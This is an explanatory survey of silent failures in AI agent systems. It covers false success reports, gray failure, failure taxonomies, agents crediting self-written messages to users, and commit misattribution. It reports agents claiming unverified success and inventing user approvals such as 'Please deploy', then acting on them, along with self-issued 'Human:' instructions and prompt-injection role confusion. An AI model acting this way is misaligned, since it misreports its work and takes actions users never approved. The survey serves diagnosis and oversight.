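# Silent failures in AI agent systems: wrong attribution, false reports of success and monitoring that stays green

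## What makes an agent's failure silent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a file system, a web browser or another company's programming interface (API). Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run scheduled jobs, sometimes with several agents sharing one task. Ordinary software often fails visibly, by crashing or showing an error message. A failure is silent when its error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The agent reports that it has finished, the monitoring page stays green, and people rely on the result until a customer complains.

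### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and stores the history. A tool call is one such request, for example to open a file or query a database, and the harness returns the result to the model as text. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work. A trace is the record of a run's messages, tool calls and results, in order. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) observe in *Annotrace* that every study of why agents fail begins with people labelling traces by hand.

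Four more terms come from software engineering. A commit is a set of changes to a code base, saved with an author's name and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the shared version of the code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. A health check is a request that monitoring software sends to a service at short intervals to see whether it responds.

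### An invented example: the refund endpoint

In a hypothetical case, an online shop wants its support staff to be able to refund customers with one click. A developer asks an agent to add a refund endpoint, an address in the shop's payment service to which the support software can send an order number. The service should then instruct the payment provider to return the money, and should mark the order as refunded.

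The lead agent plans the work and hands the coding to a subagent. The subagent's code sends the payment provider the shop's order number instead of the provider's own payment number. The provider's system finds no matching payment and returns an empty list with status 200, the standard web code for a successful request. The subagent's code checks only the status, so it marks the order as refunded even though no money has moved.

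Five signals could have warned the developer.

| Signal | What the developer sees | Why it reads "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code (the number a program returns when it ends) | 0, meaning success | The subagent's trial refund ended with an error code. To shorten the output, the subagent had piped it through a second program, and the command line returned that program's code. |
| Author in the log | The developer's own name | Both agents work under the developer's account, and the version-control software copies the name from its settings. A colleague assumes that a person wrote the change and tried it. |
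| Agent's report | "Refund endpoint added and verified" | The subagent took the 0 for a successful trial, and the lead agent repeated its summary without opening the code. |
| Test result | All tests pass | The subagent's test replaces the payment provider with a stand-in that confirms every refund. |
| Dashboard | Green, no errors | The health check contacts a different address in the service, and the refund endpoint returns 200 even when no money moves. |

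Except for the author's name and the agent's report, these readings are accurate about something. The zero is the correct exit code of the program that trimmed the output, and the tests do pass against the stand-in. But none of the five depends on the relevant state, meaning what is actually the case rather than what anyone reports. Here, that state is the provider's record of money returned. The error left evidence in the trial script's exit code and again in the empty list, but each was lost when one program passed its result to another.

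If the subagent had instead written that it could not confirm the refund with the provider, the code would contain the same bug, but the developer would know to look. Researchers call that an honest failure. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on what happens to the signal after the fault, and a bug that one harness reports can go unreported in another.

### Definitions in use

Silent failure has no agreed definition, so studies count different cases. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one assistant system in daily operation, counts cases in which some part of the system registered the error but no person was told of it "in actionable form". This includes cases where an alert arrived but carried no usable information about the cause. Wu also coined "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false output.

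Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers a narrower case, false success, in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the system's state shows that it did not. A program compares the final state of a simulated customer-service system with the state the task required, and only runs that fail this comparison can count as false successes.

Security researchers define silent failure in relation to the test suite. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term for code that passes its tests but is insecure. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) turns a similar idea into a sequence of checks: the code must parse, its imports must resolve, the original functions and classes must survive, and any tests supplied with the task must pass. If security analysis flags a patch that passed every check, the patch becomes a candidate for an annotator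 to examine.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that deliver model output, uses "silent" only for responses that return status 200 and pass every standard health check but have the wrong content. The service may, for instance, have dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model. *RITE* (2026) counts only an incorrect intermediate value as a silent error and excludes failures of planning, collaboration and reasoning.

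These definitions classify a variant of the refund endpoint differently. Suppose the money arrives, but any logged-in customer can refund any order. The security studies count this as a silent failure once analysis exposes the hole. Advani's measure would score the run as a success, because the money and the order record match the task. Wu's definition also fits badly, because there is no error signal yet to miss. If a support agent tells a customer her refund is on its way but never issues it, that is a false success, but a study of insecure code would have nothing to examine. If a nightly job that reconciles refunds stops running and writes the reason to a file nobody reads, Wu's definition applies even though no agent has claimed anything. Because these studies count different failures, their percentages cannot be added together or ranked.

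When a tool fails without an error, an agent may not notice, or may notice and be unable to recover. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested production APIs that return zero rows when a request uses a term outside their accepted vocabulary. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on an empty result. In 11 of those, the agent tried another value before answering, but none recovered any data. The agents had not been shown the accepted terms, so they guessed synonyms, moving from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity". The user received a false negative in 41% of cases, an unhedged one in 28%, and an invented figure in 12%. Most responses did hedge, but a hedge leaves the user to work out what went wrong, and the user knows less about the failed query than the agent did.

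Even an explicit warning may not help. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned about a suspect tool result lowered their stated confidence, and many mentioned the warning, but they still tended to give a number. A short prompt that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Wu's requirement that a signal be actionable seems to hold for agents as well as for people, because without the prompt the agents had no accepted way to act on the warning.

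### Gray failure and differential observability

Engineers of large computer systems met this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) argued that subtle faults caused most of the incidents they examined in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Designers of fault-tolerant systems commonly assume that a component either works or stops. A gray failure is a fault in between, such as random packet loss or a severe slowdown, where the component keeps running but performs badly.

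Huang and colleagues define gray failure in terms of a system and the "apps" that use it, which can be programs, users or operators. Inside the system, an observer gathers evidence about its health, and a reactor starts repairs when the observer finds a fault. Gray failure occurs when at least one app observes that the system is unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, a difference they call differential observability. If both detect the fault, it is an ordinary crash and repair begins. Repair can start before users suffer if only the observer detects the fault. In a gray failure, users suffer but the reactor doesn't start repairs because the observer has found no fault.

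Their simplest case is a service whose request handler has jammed while its heartbeat module keeps sending regular "still alive" messages. A detector that relies on heartbeats reports the system as healthy even though no client can use it. In another case, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. Their heartbeats still reached the manager through the host computer, bypassing the broken connection, so recovery didn't begin until a user reported the problem. The refund endpoint has the same structure, with the customer as the app and the health check as the observer.

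Redundancy can make matters worse. If a data centre has *n* core switches and a request fans out to *m* servers, the probability that the request crosses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 4 switches and 20 servers this exceeds 99%, so one switch that drops packets at random can delay nearly every request. Spare switches help when a switch stops, because traffic moves to the others, but traffic keeps flowing through a switch that still runs and drops packets. A task that an agent divides among many subagents has a similar weakness if the result needs all of their answers.

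Gray failure also leads to wrong attribution. When a storage or network fault crashed a virtual machine, the computing cluster's detector could attribute the crash to the computing software. Teams responsible for different subsystems then blamed one another because no one had clear evidence of the cause.

Huang and colleagues proposed narrowing the gap by measuring something close to what the app experiences, for example by sending test traffic between servers. They did not think the gap could close completely, because a cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses its systems, and heavy probing can burden a service that is already struggling.

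The analogy with agents is limited because gray failure requires that some user notices the fault. The insecure refund endpoint hurts no one until somebody abuses it, so in the 2017 scheme it would count as no failure, or at most a latent one. A user who asks an agent a question because they don't know the answer may never notice an error. Wu adds that a fail-plausible system gives the human a false signal, whereas in gray failure the detector is missing a signal.

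### Attempts to classify and count

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the first large classification of failures in multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The NeurIPS version describes the 150 traces analyzed to build the taxonomy and a dataset of more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design or specification, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying the result.

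The team reports strong agreement between annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, based on three people labelling 15 traces. Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's work, labelled most of the dataset, and its kappa was 0.77. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, wrongly credits human experts with every annotation, but he lists the share of each mode. The three verification modes (stopping too early, checking too little, and checking wrongly) come closest to silent failure and add up to 23.5%. One trace shows a chess program that passed superficial checks but was still defective.

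MAST's measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Its traces come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and the failure rates of 41 to 87% that Meiklejohn cites describe those systems. Its categories have lasted better, though *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several of them, such as loss of the conversation history, arise only when agents share one process, not when each agent keeps its own private context.

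MAST also sorts runs by outcome, and a successful outcome can hide errors made along the way. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST, for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome. It found at least one such error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Of the 225 errors in successful runs, agents carried 51 forward without repair. An LLM judge did the labelling here too, and human auditors found errors it had missed, so the shares may be too low. Many of the errors were also trivial, or obvious when they happened, such as a tool call that timed out. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that a correct result is a poor guide to the process behind it than as a count of silent failures.

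*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a suite for testing multi-agent systems, classes 75.17% of failures as silent. This figure is nearly identical to the previous one but has a quite different meaning. It is a share of failed runs, not all runs. If a system answered 70% of its questions correctly and its failures followed the same pattern, about 23% of its runs would be silent failures.

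This study calls a failure silent when the system returns a missing or underspecified answer (47.61% of failures) or a wrong fact (27.66%) without raising an error. Those two shares add up to 75.27%, so the published total is slightly off. The study counts empty answers (15.96%) as explicit failures, along with crashes and timeouts. The boundary between explicit and silent failures is unstable. When one system replied that its tools could not answer the question, one LLM judge classified the reply as an empty answer, which is explicit, and another classified it as a wrong fact, which is silent.

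There are good reasons not to apply Ma and colleagues' 75% figure to coding systems, where the silent share could be lower or higher. Their study provides no way to tell which. None of its 12 example systems writes software as its main task; they cover areas such as finance, marketing, travel and question answering. The failure analysis comes from a part of the study that concentrates on three question-answering designs, run mostly on small models. A wrong answer to a factual question raises no error because nothing in those systems can detect it. In coding, compilers, test suites and exit codes expose some mistakes but, as the refund endpoint illustrates, can also give false assurance about others.

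### The claim that silent failure is inevitable

Liu (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, that silent failures follow from a law he calls the Entropy Principle. He defines silent failures as those that occur without an external trigger, such as an attack or exhausted resources. According to the law, disorder *S* grows with the number of interaction rounds *t* as *S*(*t*) = *S*₀e^(α*t*), where *S*₀ is the initial disorder and α is a constant for each system. Liu works at a company, and the paper proposes his own protocols as the remedy.

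The evidence does not support a law of exponential growth. Liu defines disorder, *S*, as a weighted average of three quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 1, whereas an exponential grows without limit. In the text, Liu gives the growth rate α as about 0.0046, so disorder doubles about every 150 rounds, but a caption in the same paper gives 0.040 for an unprotected system, which would mean doubling about every 17 rounds.

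The highest corruption rates, 72 to 98% of trials, come from tests in which 2 to 10 workers wrote to the same data at once without protection. Programmers have long known this fault as a race condition, and it can occur without a language model. When some workers read while others wrote, corruption fell from 34.15% with two workers to 7.19% with ten, which doesn't fit Liu's premise that more complex systems decay faster. In his suite of realistic file and reporting tasks, every group produced correct artifacts in every trial, including the group without his protocols, although that group had a lower composite quality score (0.90 against 1.00). Liu's relay tests, which measure loss at a handover, are more informative. When one agent passed information to another without a confirmation step, about 85 to 96% of the key points survived, and adding the step removed the loss in those tests.

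## Messages credited to the wrong speaker

An agent can go wrong before it starts work if it misidentifies who gave an instruction. Since January 2026, developers have described coding agents that wrote a message in the user's voice, mistook it for the user's instruction and carried it out. These reports are anecdotal and the frequency of the problem is unknown, but they show how an agent can act on an approval that nobody gave.

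### How a model tells speakers apart

A chat window separates the user's messages from the model's. The model itself receives one continuous sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes. Each turn goes through four steps:

1. The harness gives every entry in the history a role. The usual roles are system (instructions from whoever runs the application), user, assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool (results of tool calls).
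2. A chat template joins the entries into one sequence and puts markers around each entry to show its role.
3. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, one token at a time.
4. When the model produces the marker that ends a turn, generation stops. The harness stores the output as an assistant entry, then runs any tool the model requested or waits for the user.

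Claude's 2023 format marked the user's turn with the plain text "Human:". Willison observed in *Claude: How to use system prompts* that the system prompt was just the text before the first "Human:", and that OpenAI's more structured format was also joined into one string underneath. Companies have since moved to special markers that software inserts and users can't control. These markers still work only because the model has learned in training what usually follows them.

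In a stored history, the role "user" also doesn't mean that a person typed the text. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user, yet user messages also carry tool results, in blocks of their own type. For *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), one developer counted 17,305 user entries in 88 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By that count, 86.7% were not plausibly human input, and nearly all of those were tool results. The dataset is small and personal.

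### The reported cases

Gareth Dwyer, a developer, had been running Claude Code and similar agents with permission prompts switched off since about June 2025. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) recounts asking Claude to preview an article and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published again.

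In Dwyer's second case, Claude searched for cheap flights and asked whether to try again for some missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, saying that the results were enough and that he would check the missing routes by hand.

Dwyer (2026) returned to the subject in April with examples from other people in *Claude mixes up who said what*. The article describes a Reddit user whose agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI processor) and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. Another developer, nathell, shared a transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own words as the user's approval.

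Two people who used Claude Code to monitor training runs reported the same behaviour that month on the forum LessWrong, in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Between checks, the agent wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:" and then obeyed them. Some of these messages changed how it monitored the runs. They had seen this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as the underlying model.

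A commenter there supplied an excerpt from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished, and the next line read "Yes, please commit", followed by a request to change a default setting "going forward". Claude had read one file when the user interrupted. If it had continued, the invented instruction would have gone into a file that guides later sessions. This time, when the user objected, Claude accepted that he hadn't written the message and said it would disregard it.

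Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months. He suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If he is right, harmless cases go unreported, and published examples can't show how common the problem is or whether it is growing.

### Model or harness?

Dwyer argues in his April article that the harness causes the error by labeling some of Claude's internal messages as the user's. This would explain why Claude insists so confidently that the user wrote them. If he is right, Claude is accurately reporting mislabeled input.

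Others think the model generates the false turn. One LessWrong commenter noted that a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, can write either side of a conversation. Role markers normally keep a chat model on its own side, and the commenter suspected they had somehow failed. A model ends its turn by writing a special end marker. If it writes "Human:" in ordinary letters instead, software that watches only for the marker will let it continue. Dwyer added an update after readers reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Some had noticed it mainly in conversations near the maximum length the model can process.

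Both kinds of fault exist. The clearest vendor statement concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In May 2026 a user reported, in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it as my input*, that the agent had offered three options and then answered a message choosing option B, which he had not sent. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs:

- The editor sometimes added "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off." after a complete reply, and the model obeyed.
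- The model copied role labels from its prompt into its output. Because the software didn't escape these labels (mark them as plain text), the output could look like a real user message.

Together, the bugs created a loop that used up part of the customer's quota. Staff later wrote that the false interruptions should be much less common in newer versions, but they were still tracking the invented "Human:" messages. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable diagnosis of Dwyer's cases.

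Other harness faults have been located in the code. A bug report by teknium1 describes an agent that shortens its message history when the history grows too long. After shortening it, the agent's code added a list of files already read, with instructions not to read them again, and stored this note as a user message.

timvisher-dd (2026) traced the opposite error in a program that connects Claude to code editors. When a background command finished, the model produced an extra turn, which stayed in a buffer. The program then processed that leftover turn in place of the user's next message, so the model responded to the background task and not to the user's "yes". Here a real approval went missing.

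A raw trace could settle individual cases if it included the exact requests the harness sent to the model, the exact responses, and a separate record of what the person typed.

| What the raw trace shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The false message is in the model's output, and the action follows in the same output | The model. The harness had no chance to relabel the text before the model acted. |
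| The false message is in the model's output, the next request labels it as assistant text, and the model still obeys it as the user's | The model |
| The false message is in the model's output, but the next request labels it as user text | Both. The model wrote the message and the harness stored it under the wrong role. |
| The false message first appears in a request, under the user role, and the person typed nothing that matches | The harness, or another program that writes to the history |

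Dwyer published screenshots, which show only how the harness displayed the conversation. The LessWrong excerpt has the same limit. The false "Yes, please commit" has the same bullet as Claude's replies, but so does the notice about the background agent, so the bullet doesn't establish who wrote the message.

### What the labels do inside a model

Two 2026 studies make the model-side explanation more plausible. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the model's internal state. They describe that state at each token as *h* ≈ *c* + 1[*r* = A]·*u* + ε, where *c* is the content, *r* is the message's role, and ε is everything else. The term 1[*r* = A] equals 1 for an assistant message and 0 otherwise, so only the model's own messages carry the mark *u*.

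They found such a mark in 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Only seven models recognised their own messages when asked who had written them, and all seven carried the mark. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others.

The team then edited the mark. Giving a model's own message the values of a user message cut the rate of "you" to at most 0.07 in all seven set-ups tested. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely. In some set-ups, the edits also changed which role the model played in a guessing game whose rules depended on who had written a message, even though nobody asked it about authorship. How a model identifies the speaker therefore depends partly on an internal signal, and changing that signal can change the model's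 behaviour.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested what happens when a text's role label and its style disagree. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise each role using the same neutral web text wrapped in different role markers. They then applied it to real user messages that they had relabelled as tool output. Across four open models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. A sentence declaring that the following text was from the user could also shift the probe's reading.

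These results are compatible. Li and colleagues kept the wording fixed, so only the label could make a difference. Ye and colleagues used text whose wording conflicted with its label, and the wording usually had the stronger effect. Two models that appear in both studies, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, can recognise their own messages in the first test, but in the second they represent user-style text as the user's despite its tool label.

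This could explain why Claude took "Please deploy" for Dwyer's words, since the sentence sounds like something a user would write, even under an assistant label. It does not explain why Claude wrote the sentence. Neither study reports on Claude, and the closest measurement used user-style text labelled as tool output, not as the model's own.

### Subagents and shared session identifiers

Some developers suspect that subagents cause the confusion. Dwyer thought Claude Code had begun to use them more, and less well, when his cases appeared. In *Who Said What to Whom*, Nwaneri describes a developer who sent Claude Code an error message and got the reply "Commit these changes?" He asked "What changes?" and Claude started committing. When shown a screenshot, Claude attributed the mix-up to subagents updating the conversation history out of order.

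That account is weak evidence, because a model has no access to the harness's internal workings beyond the text it receives. To support it, Nwaneri cites issue 7881 in Claude Code's public bug tracker as confirmation that subagents share a session identifier. He concludes that tracking which agent said what is "architecturally impossible". But users can open issues, so an issue number doesn't show that Anthropic accepted the diagnosis.

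Anthropic's developer documentation supports part of the claim. It describes hooks, functions in the developer's own program that the harness calls at set points. Every hook receives a session identifier, and a hook that runs inside a subagent also receives an agent identifier and an agent type. Two subagents that share a session can therefore be told apart, at least in versions that supply these fields. If a log keeps only the session identifier, the two can be confused, a problem related to wrong author names in commits.

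A shared identifier would not by itself produce a false user message, because the model doesn't see it unless the harness puts it in the text. Message order is a likelier cause. If a background result arrives just after the agent has asked a question, it appears where the answer would normally be, as in the LessWrong excerpt. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page on an independent website, lists another issue in which the model reportedly invented tool output and "even a user instruction" after part of a batch of parallel tool calls was cancelled. The report is second-hand, but it also suggests that the problem arises when an expected reply is missing or out of place.

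### Approvals the model cannot write

An ordinary hallucination, such as an invented citation, is a false statement about the world that a reader can check against a source. A message wrongly credited to the user also carries the user's authority. An agent that would normally wait for approval before publishing a draft or deleting a server now has what looks like consent. The history may then show the decision as the user's, and the agent may repeat that version when asked, as Dwyer found.

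Better labelling removes some causes of misattribution. Anthropic lets an application insert system messages partway through a conversation, so the harness can put its own notes there, such as a notice that files on disk have changed, instead of storing them as user text. The documentation warns against putting web pages or raw tool output in these messages, since Claude would treat them as the operator's instructions. But correct labels can't stop a model from writing a false turn, or from judging who wrote a message by its style rather than its label.

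A stronger remedy is to take approval out of the conversation. Before a risky tool call, the harness pauses and either shows the user an approval button or calls a permission hook in the developer's program. It runs the tool only if approval arrives by that route, so the model can't approve the call by writing "Yes, please commit" itself. The approval should also specify the exact action and expire after one use, so that consent to one commit can't cover a later deployment.

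The case Nwaneri describes shows both the value and the drawback of this arrangement. When the developer stopped the commit, an approval window appeared, and Claude could not answer it for him. He refused, but the requests kept coming. A person who faces the same request many times may eventually click yes without reading it. The argument for such a channel rests on its design, since none of these sources measures how many false approvals it would stop.

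Dwyer had switched this protection off. When commenters told him to give the agent less access, he replied that they were missing the point, because he had learned over months of use what mistakes to expect and this one was different. His complaint about the bug is fair, but a permission prompt would have stopped the draft from going out whichever explanation is right. The prompt would have had to cover the command line as well as the deployment skill, because his agents could also read his SSH configuration, which holds the settings for connecting to his servers, and could have used it to reach the same site.

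## Commits and logs credited to the wrong agent

In the refund example, the log lists the developer as the author of code that a subagent wrote, even though git, the version-control software most programmers use, was working normally. Unlike a wrong speaker label, which misleads the agent during a conversation, a wrong author misleads people who later use the record to decide whom to ask about a fault, which tool to buy or how closely to check a change.

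### How a name gets onto a commit

Git stores an author and a committer with every commit. The author should be whoever wrote the change, and the committer whoever added it to the history. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor sent by email. Git fills in both fields from configuration on the local machine, unless a command overrides them, and doesn't check either, so a developer could enter a stranger's name and email address. An agent running in a developer's terminal uses the developer's configuration, so its commits carry the developer's name.

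A commit can also name co-authors in a trailer, a line of text at the end of its message. Hora and Robbes (2026) explain in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that the code-hosting service GitHub displays anyone named after "Co-authored-by:" as an additional author. Many coding agents add such a line, but it is optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code can replace its line with any text, and that users and administrators of Cursor can turn its line off. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting GitHub's agent Copilot in three consecutive releases.

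Log entries can also be credited to the wrong agent, because the program that writes an entry fills in its agent field. A subagent that inherits its parent's settings can therefore log its actions under the parent's name.

A digital signature is better evidence of who made a commit than the author's name, which is unverified on its own. Software computes the signature from the commit and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that commit. A login also helps, because it ties each upload to an account on the hosting service, whatever name the commit carries.

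### The MIP\* = RE audit

Researchers who study public repositories rarely know who really wrote each commit, so they can't say how many agent commits the labels miss. One recent project helps answer this because its team reports that language-model agents wrote all the code and made every commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents translated a long proof from quantum computing into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the published proof and audited the result.

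The team then examined the git history, which gives a very different picture. Of 2,778 commits, 464 were credited to accounts named after agents and 2,314 to people's accounts. In 324 of the commits under people's accounts, a trailer named an agent as co-author. In total, 788 commits (28.4%) carried an agent's name, while the other 1,990 look like human work. In the early phase, agents ran in the developers' own terminals, inherited the machines' git credentials and added no trailers. The team set up bot identities and trailers only later.

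A search for agent markers would therefore find little more than a quarter of the agents' commits in this repository, and a search for agent accounts alone would find 16.7%. These shares depend on when one team changed its settings, so they don't carry over to other projects. The metadata also can't confirm that agents made the 1,990 unmarked commits, so readers must rely on the team's description of its work. But the audit gives a good reason not to treat an unmarked commit as evidence of a human author.

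Some of the project's automation also depended on labels. Repair agents put a tag such as "[claude-review-fix]" in a commit's subject line, and a guard stopped automatic repairs when the five newest commits all had tags. An untagged commit reset the count, so a repair agent that omitted its tag could exceed the limit. The automated review skipped tagged commits to keep reviewers and repair agents from triggering each other forever. A tag on the wrong commit could therefore let it bypass that review, although the compiler would still check the branch.

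The usage logs also had gaps. The team recovered 56,089 records of model use, but some were missing the model's name. The team left out one set of totals because the logs lacked the identifiers needed to remove duplicates from branched sessions.

### Recognising an agent by its style

When a change has no label, its text may still point to its author. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tested this on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 labeled as human in AIDev, the public dataset that supplied them all. Ghaleb first deleted trailers, then the links and templates that vendors' tools insert, then any remaining mention of a tool's name. Ghaleb then used small language models to convert the remaining text and code into lists of numbers, and trained another model to place pull requests by the same agent close together.

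Ghaleb reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). On a sample that limited the dominance of the most common agents, descriptions and commit messages together gave an average F1 of 0.890. Adding measurements such as message length and the number of changed files raised it to 0.909. The code alone gave only 0.589, and adding it to everything else did not improve the score. Studies of human programmers, by contrast, find that coding style is the best clue to the author. Ghaleb suggests that agents differ less in their code because their training favours conventional code.

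Results varied widely between agents. The scores below come from descriptions and commit messages in the full dataset, where Codex accounts for 65% of the agents' pull requests.

| Agent | How AIDev identifies it | F1 with markers | F1 without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI's platform integration | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | Its own bot account | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | Its own bot account | 0.945 | 0.878 |
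| Cursor | Its committer name | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | Trailer in the commit message | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so the AIDev dataset could include only those of its pull requests that still had the trailer crediting the agent. A classifier that reads the trailer is therefore using the same text that was used to assign the label. The lower score, obtained without the trailer, is the better estimate of how recognisable the agent's writing is.

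Ghaleb's classifier separated agents from people with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample, or 0.85 using only titles and descriptions. However, not all of the 6,618 "human" pull requests were human, as at least 334 (5.0%) openly named an AI tool. The classifier was not given these disclosures, yet 39.1% of the "human" pull requests it rated over 90% likely to be an agent's contained one. This suggests that it detects real signs of agent authorship and that the dataset contains more agent work than its labels show.

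Horikawa and colleagues attempted the harder task of judging whether an agent made a single commit. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public repositories, identified those made by five agents from the account or trailer, and removed these markers. They then tested detectors on repositories held back from training. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A method based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.859, so it would rank a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human commit about 86% of the time. On a smaller sample, gpt-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, did about as well as the trained detectors.

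False alarms limit the usefulness of the detectors. Agents made only 5.9% of the test commits, or about 59 in every 1,000. Based on the published figures, the most precise detector would find 29 of those 59, but it would also wrongly flag about 59 of the 941 human commits. Only a third of its flags would be right, a precision of 0.332.

Ghaleb concludes that reliable attribution is feasible, while Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection can't replace a recorded author. Their measurements are compatible. A balanced sample doesn't show the false alarms that accumulate when agent work is rare, and a pull request contains more text than a single commit. Ghaleb's data also include Codex, one of the easiest agents to recognise. Horikawa and colleagues' more cautious conclusion is the relevant one for deciding whether a particular commit came from an agent.

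A fingerprint based largely on message style is also easy to lose. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size, with messages of similar length, the AUC of their main detector for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. Across all agents, three numbers (words in the message, changed lines and changed files) did almost as well as the full set of 32 features. Telling an agent to always write short messages might therefore remove most of the signal. People are also writing longer messages, so theirs are becoming more like the agents'.

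Vendors can also change the fingerprint without meaning to. An unchanged detector trained on commits from June 2025 scored 0.83 on Copilot in July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026. Around the low point, fewer of Copilot's messages contained its usual "Initial plan" line. New agents are also hard to identify. When Claude Code was left out of training, the word-frequency method scored 0.524 on it, little better than guessing.

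### Marked text and copied code

Developers can also put evidence of authorship into the text as an agent writes it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, consider a text by several agents that someone has copied into a report without logs or names. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens it may choose next. The pattern of shifts also depends on the preceding tokens. An auditor who holds all the keys scores how well each token fits each agent's pattern, then averages the scores over a window:

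*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) is the score of token *j* for agent *a*, and *w* is the number of tokens in the window. The agent with the highest average probably wrote that passage. A sustained change in its lead over the runner-up suggests another agent has taken over.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method credited 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models that saw only the text credited less than a third correctly. The signal did not noticeably reduce accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and school mathematics problems, though that test used only one small model.

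This approach requires every agent's operator to cooperate. Heavy rewording erodes the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not address agents that suppress or forge it, for instance to disguise their work as a rival's. Their tests used conversations, and code may be harder to mark because its syntax often leaves little choice of the next token.

When agents copy code from one another, the last agent to commit a fault may not have introduced it. Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built simulations in which three to seven agents revise a program that routes requests and adopt functions from each other. They planted a change that lets one kind of request through without confirmation. An agent with the same fault could be its source, an intermediary or an unrelated agent that made the same mistake. Their method works backwards:

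1. It finds the first version of the audited program that shows the fault.
2. It picks the three other agents whose code for the relevant function is most similar, and substitutes up to two versions from each into that program.
3. It runs each result on 23 fixed inputs and the fault check, and keeps the versions that behave exactly like the original.
4. It selects the best match, which in these tests was always the earliest, and repeats the search from that agent until it finds no earlier source.

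The method identified the exact agent and version, or correctly found no outside source, in 96.8% of 158 queries. A search that compared every version but never looked further upstream was right in 77.2%, and its errors often came from stopping at an intermediary. Choosing the agent that showed the fault first was right in 42.4% of cases, and choosing by textual similarity was right in 20.9%.

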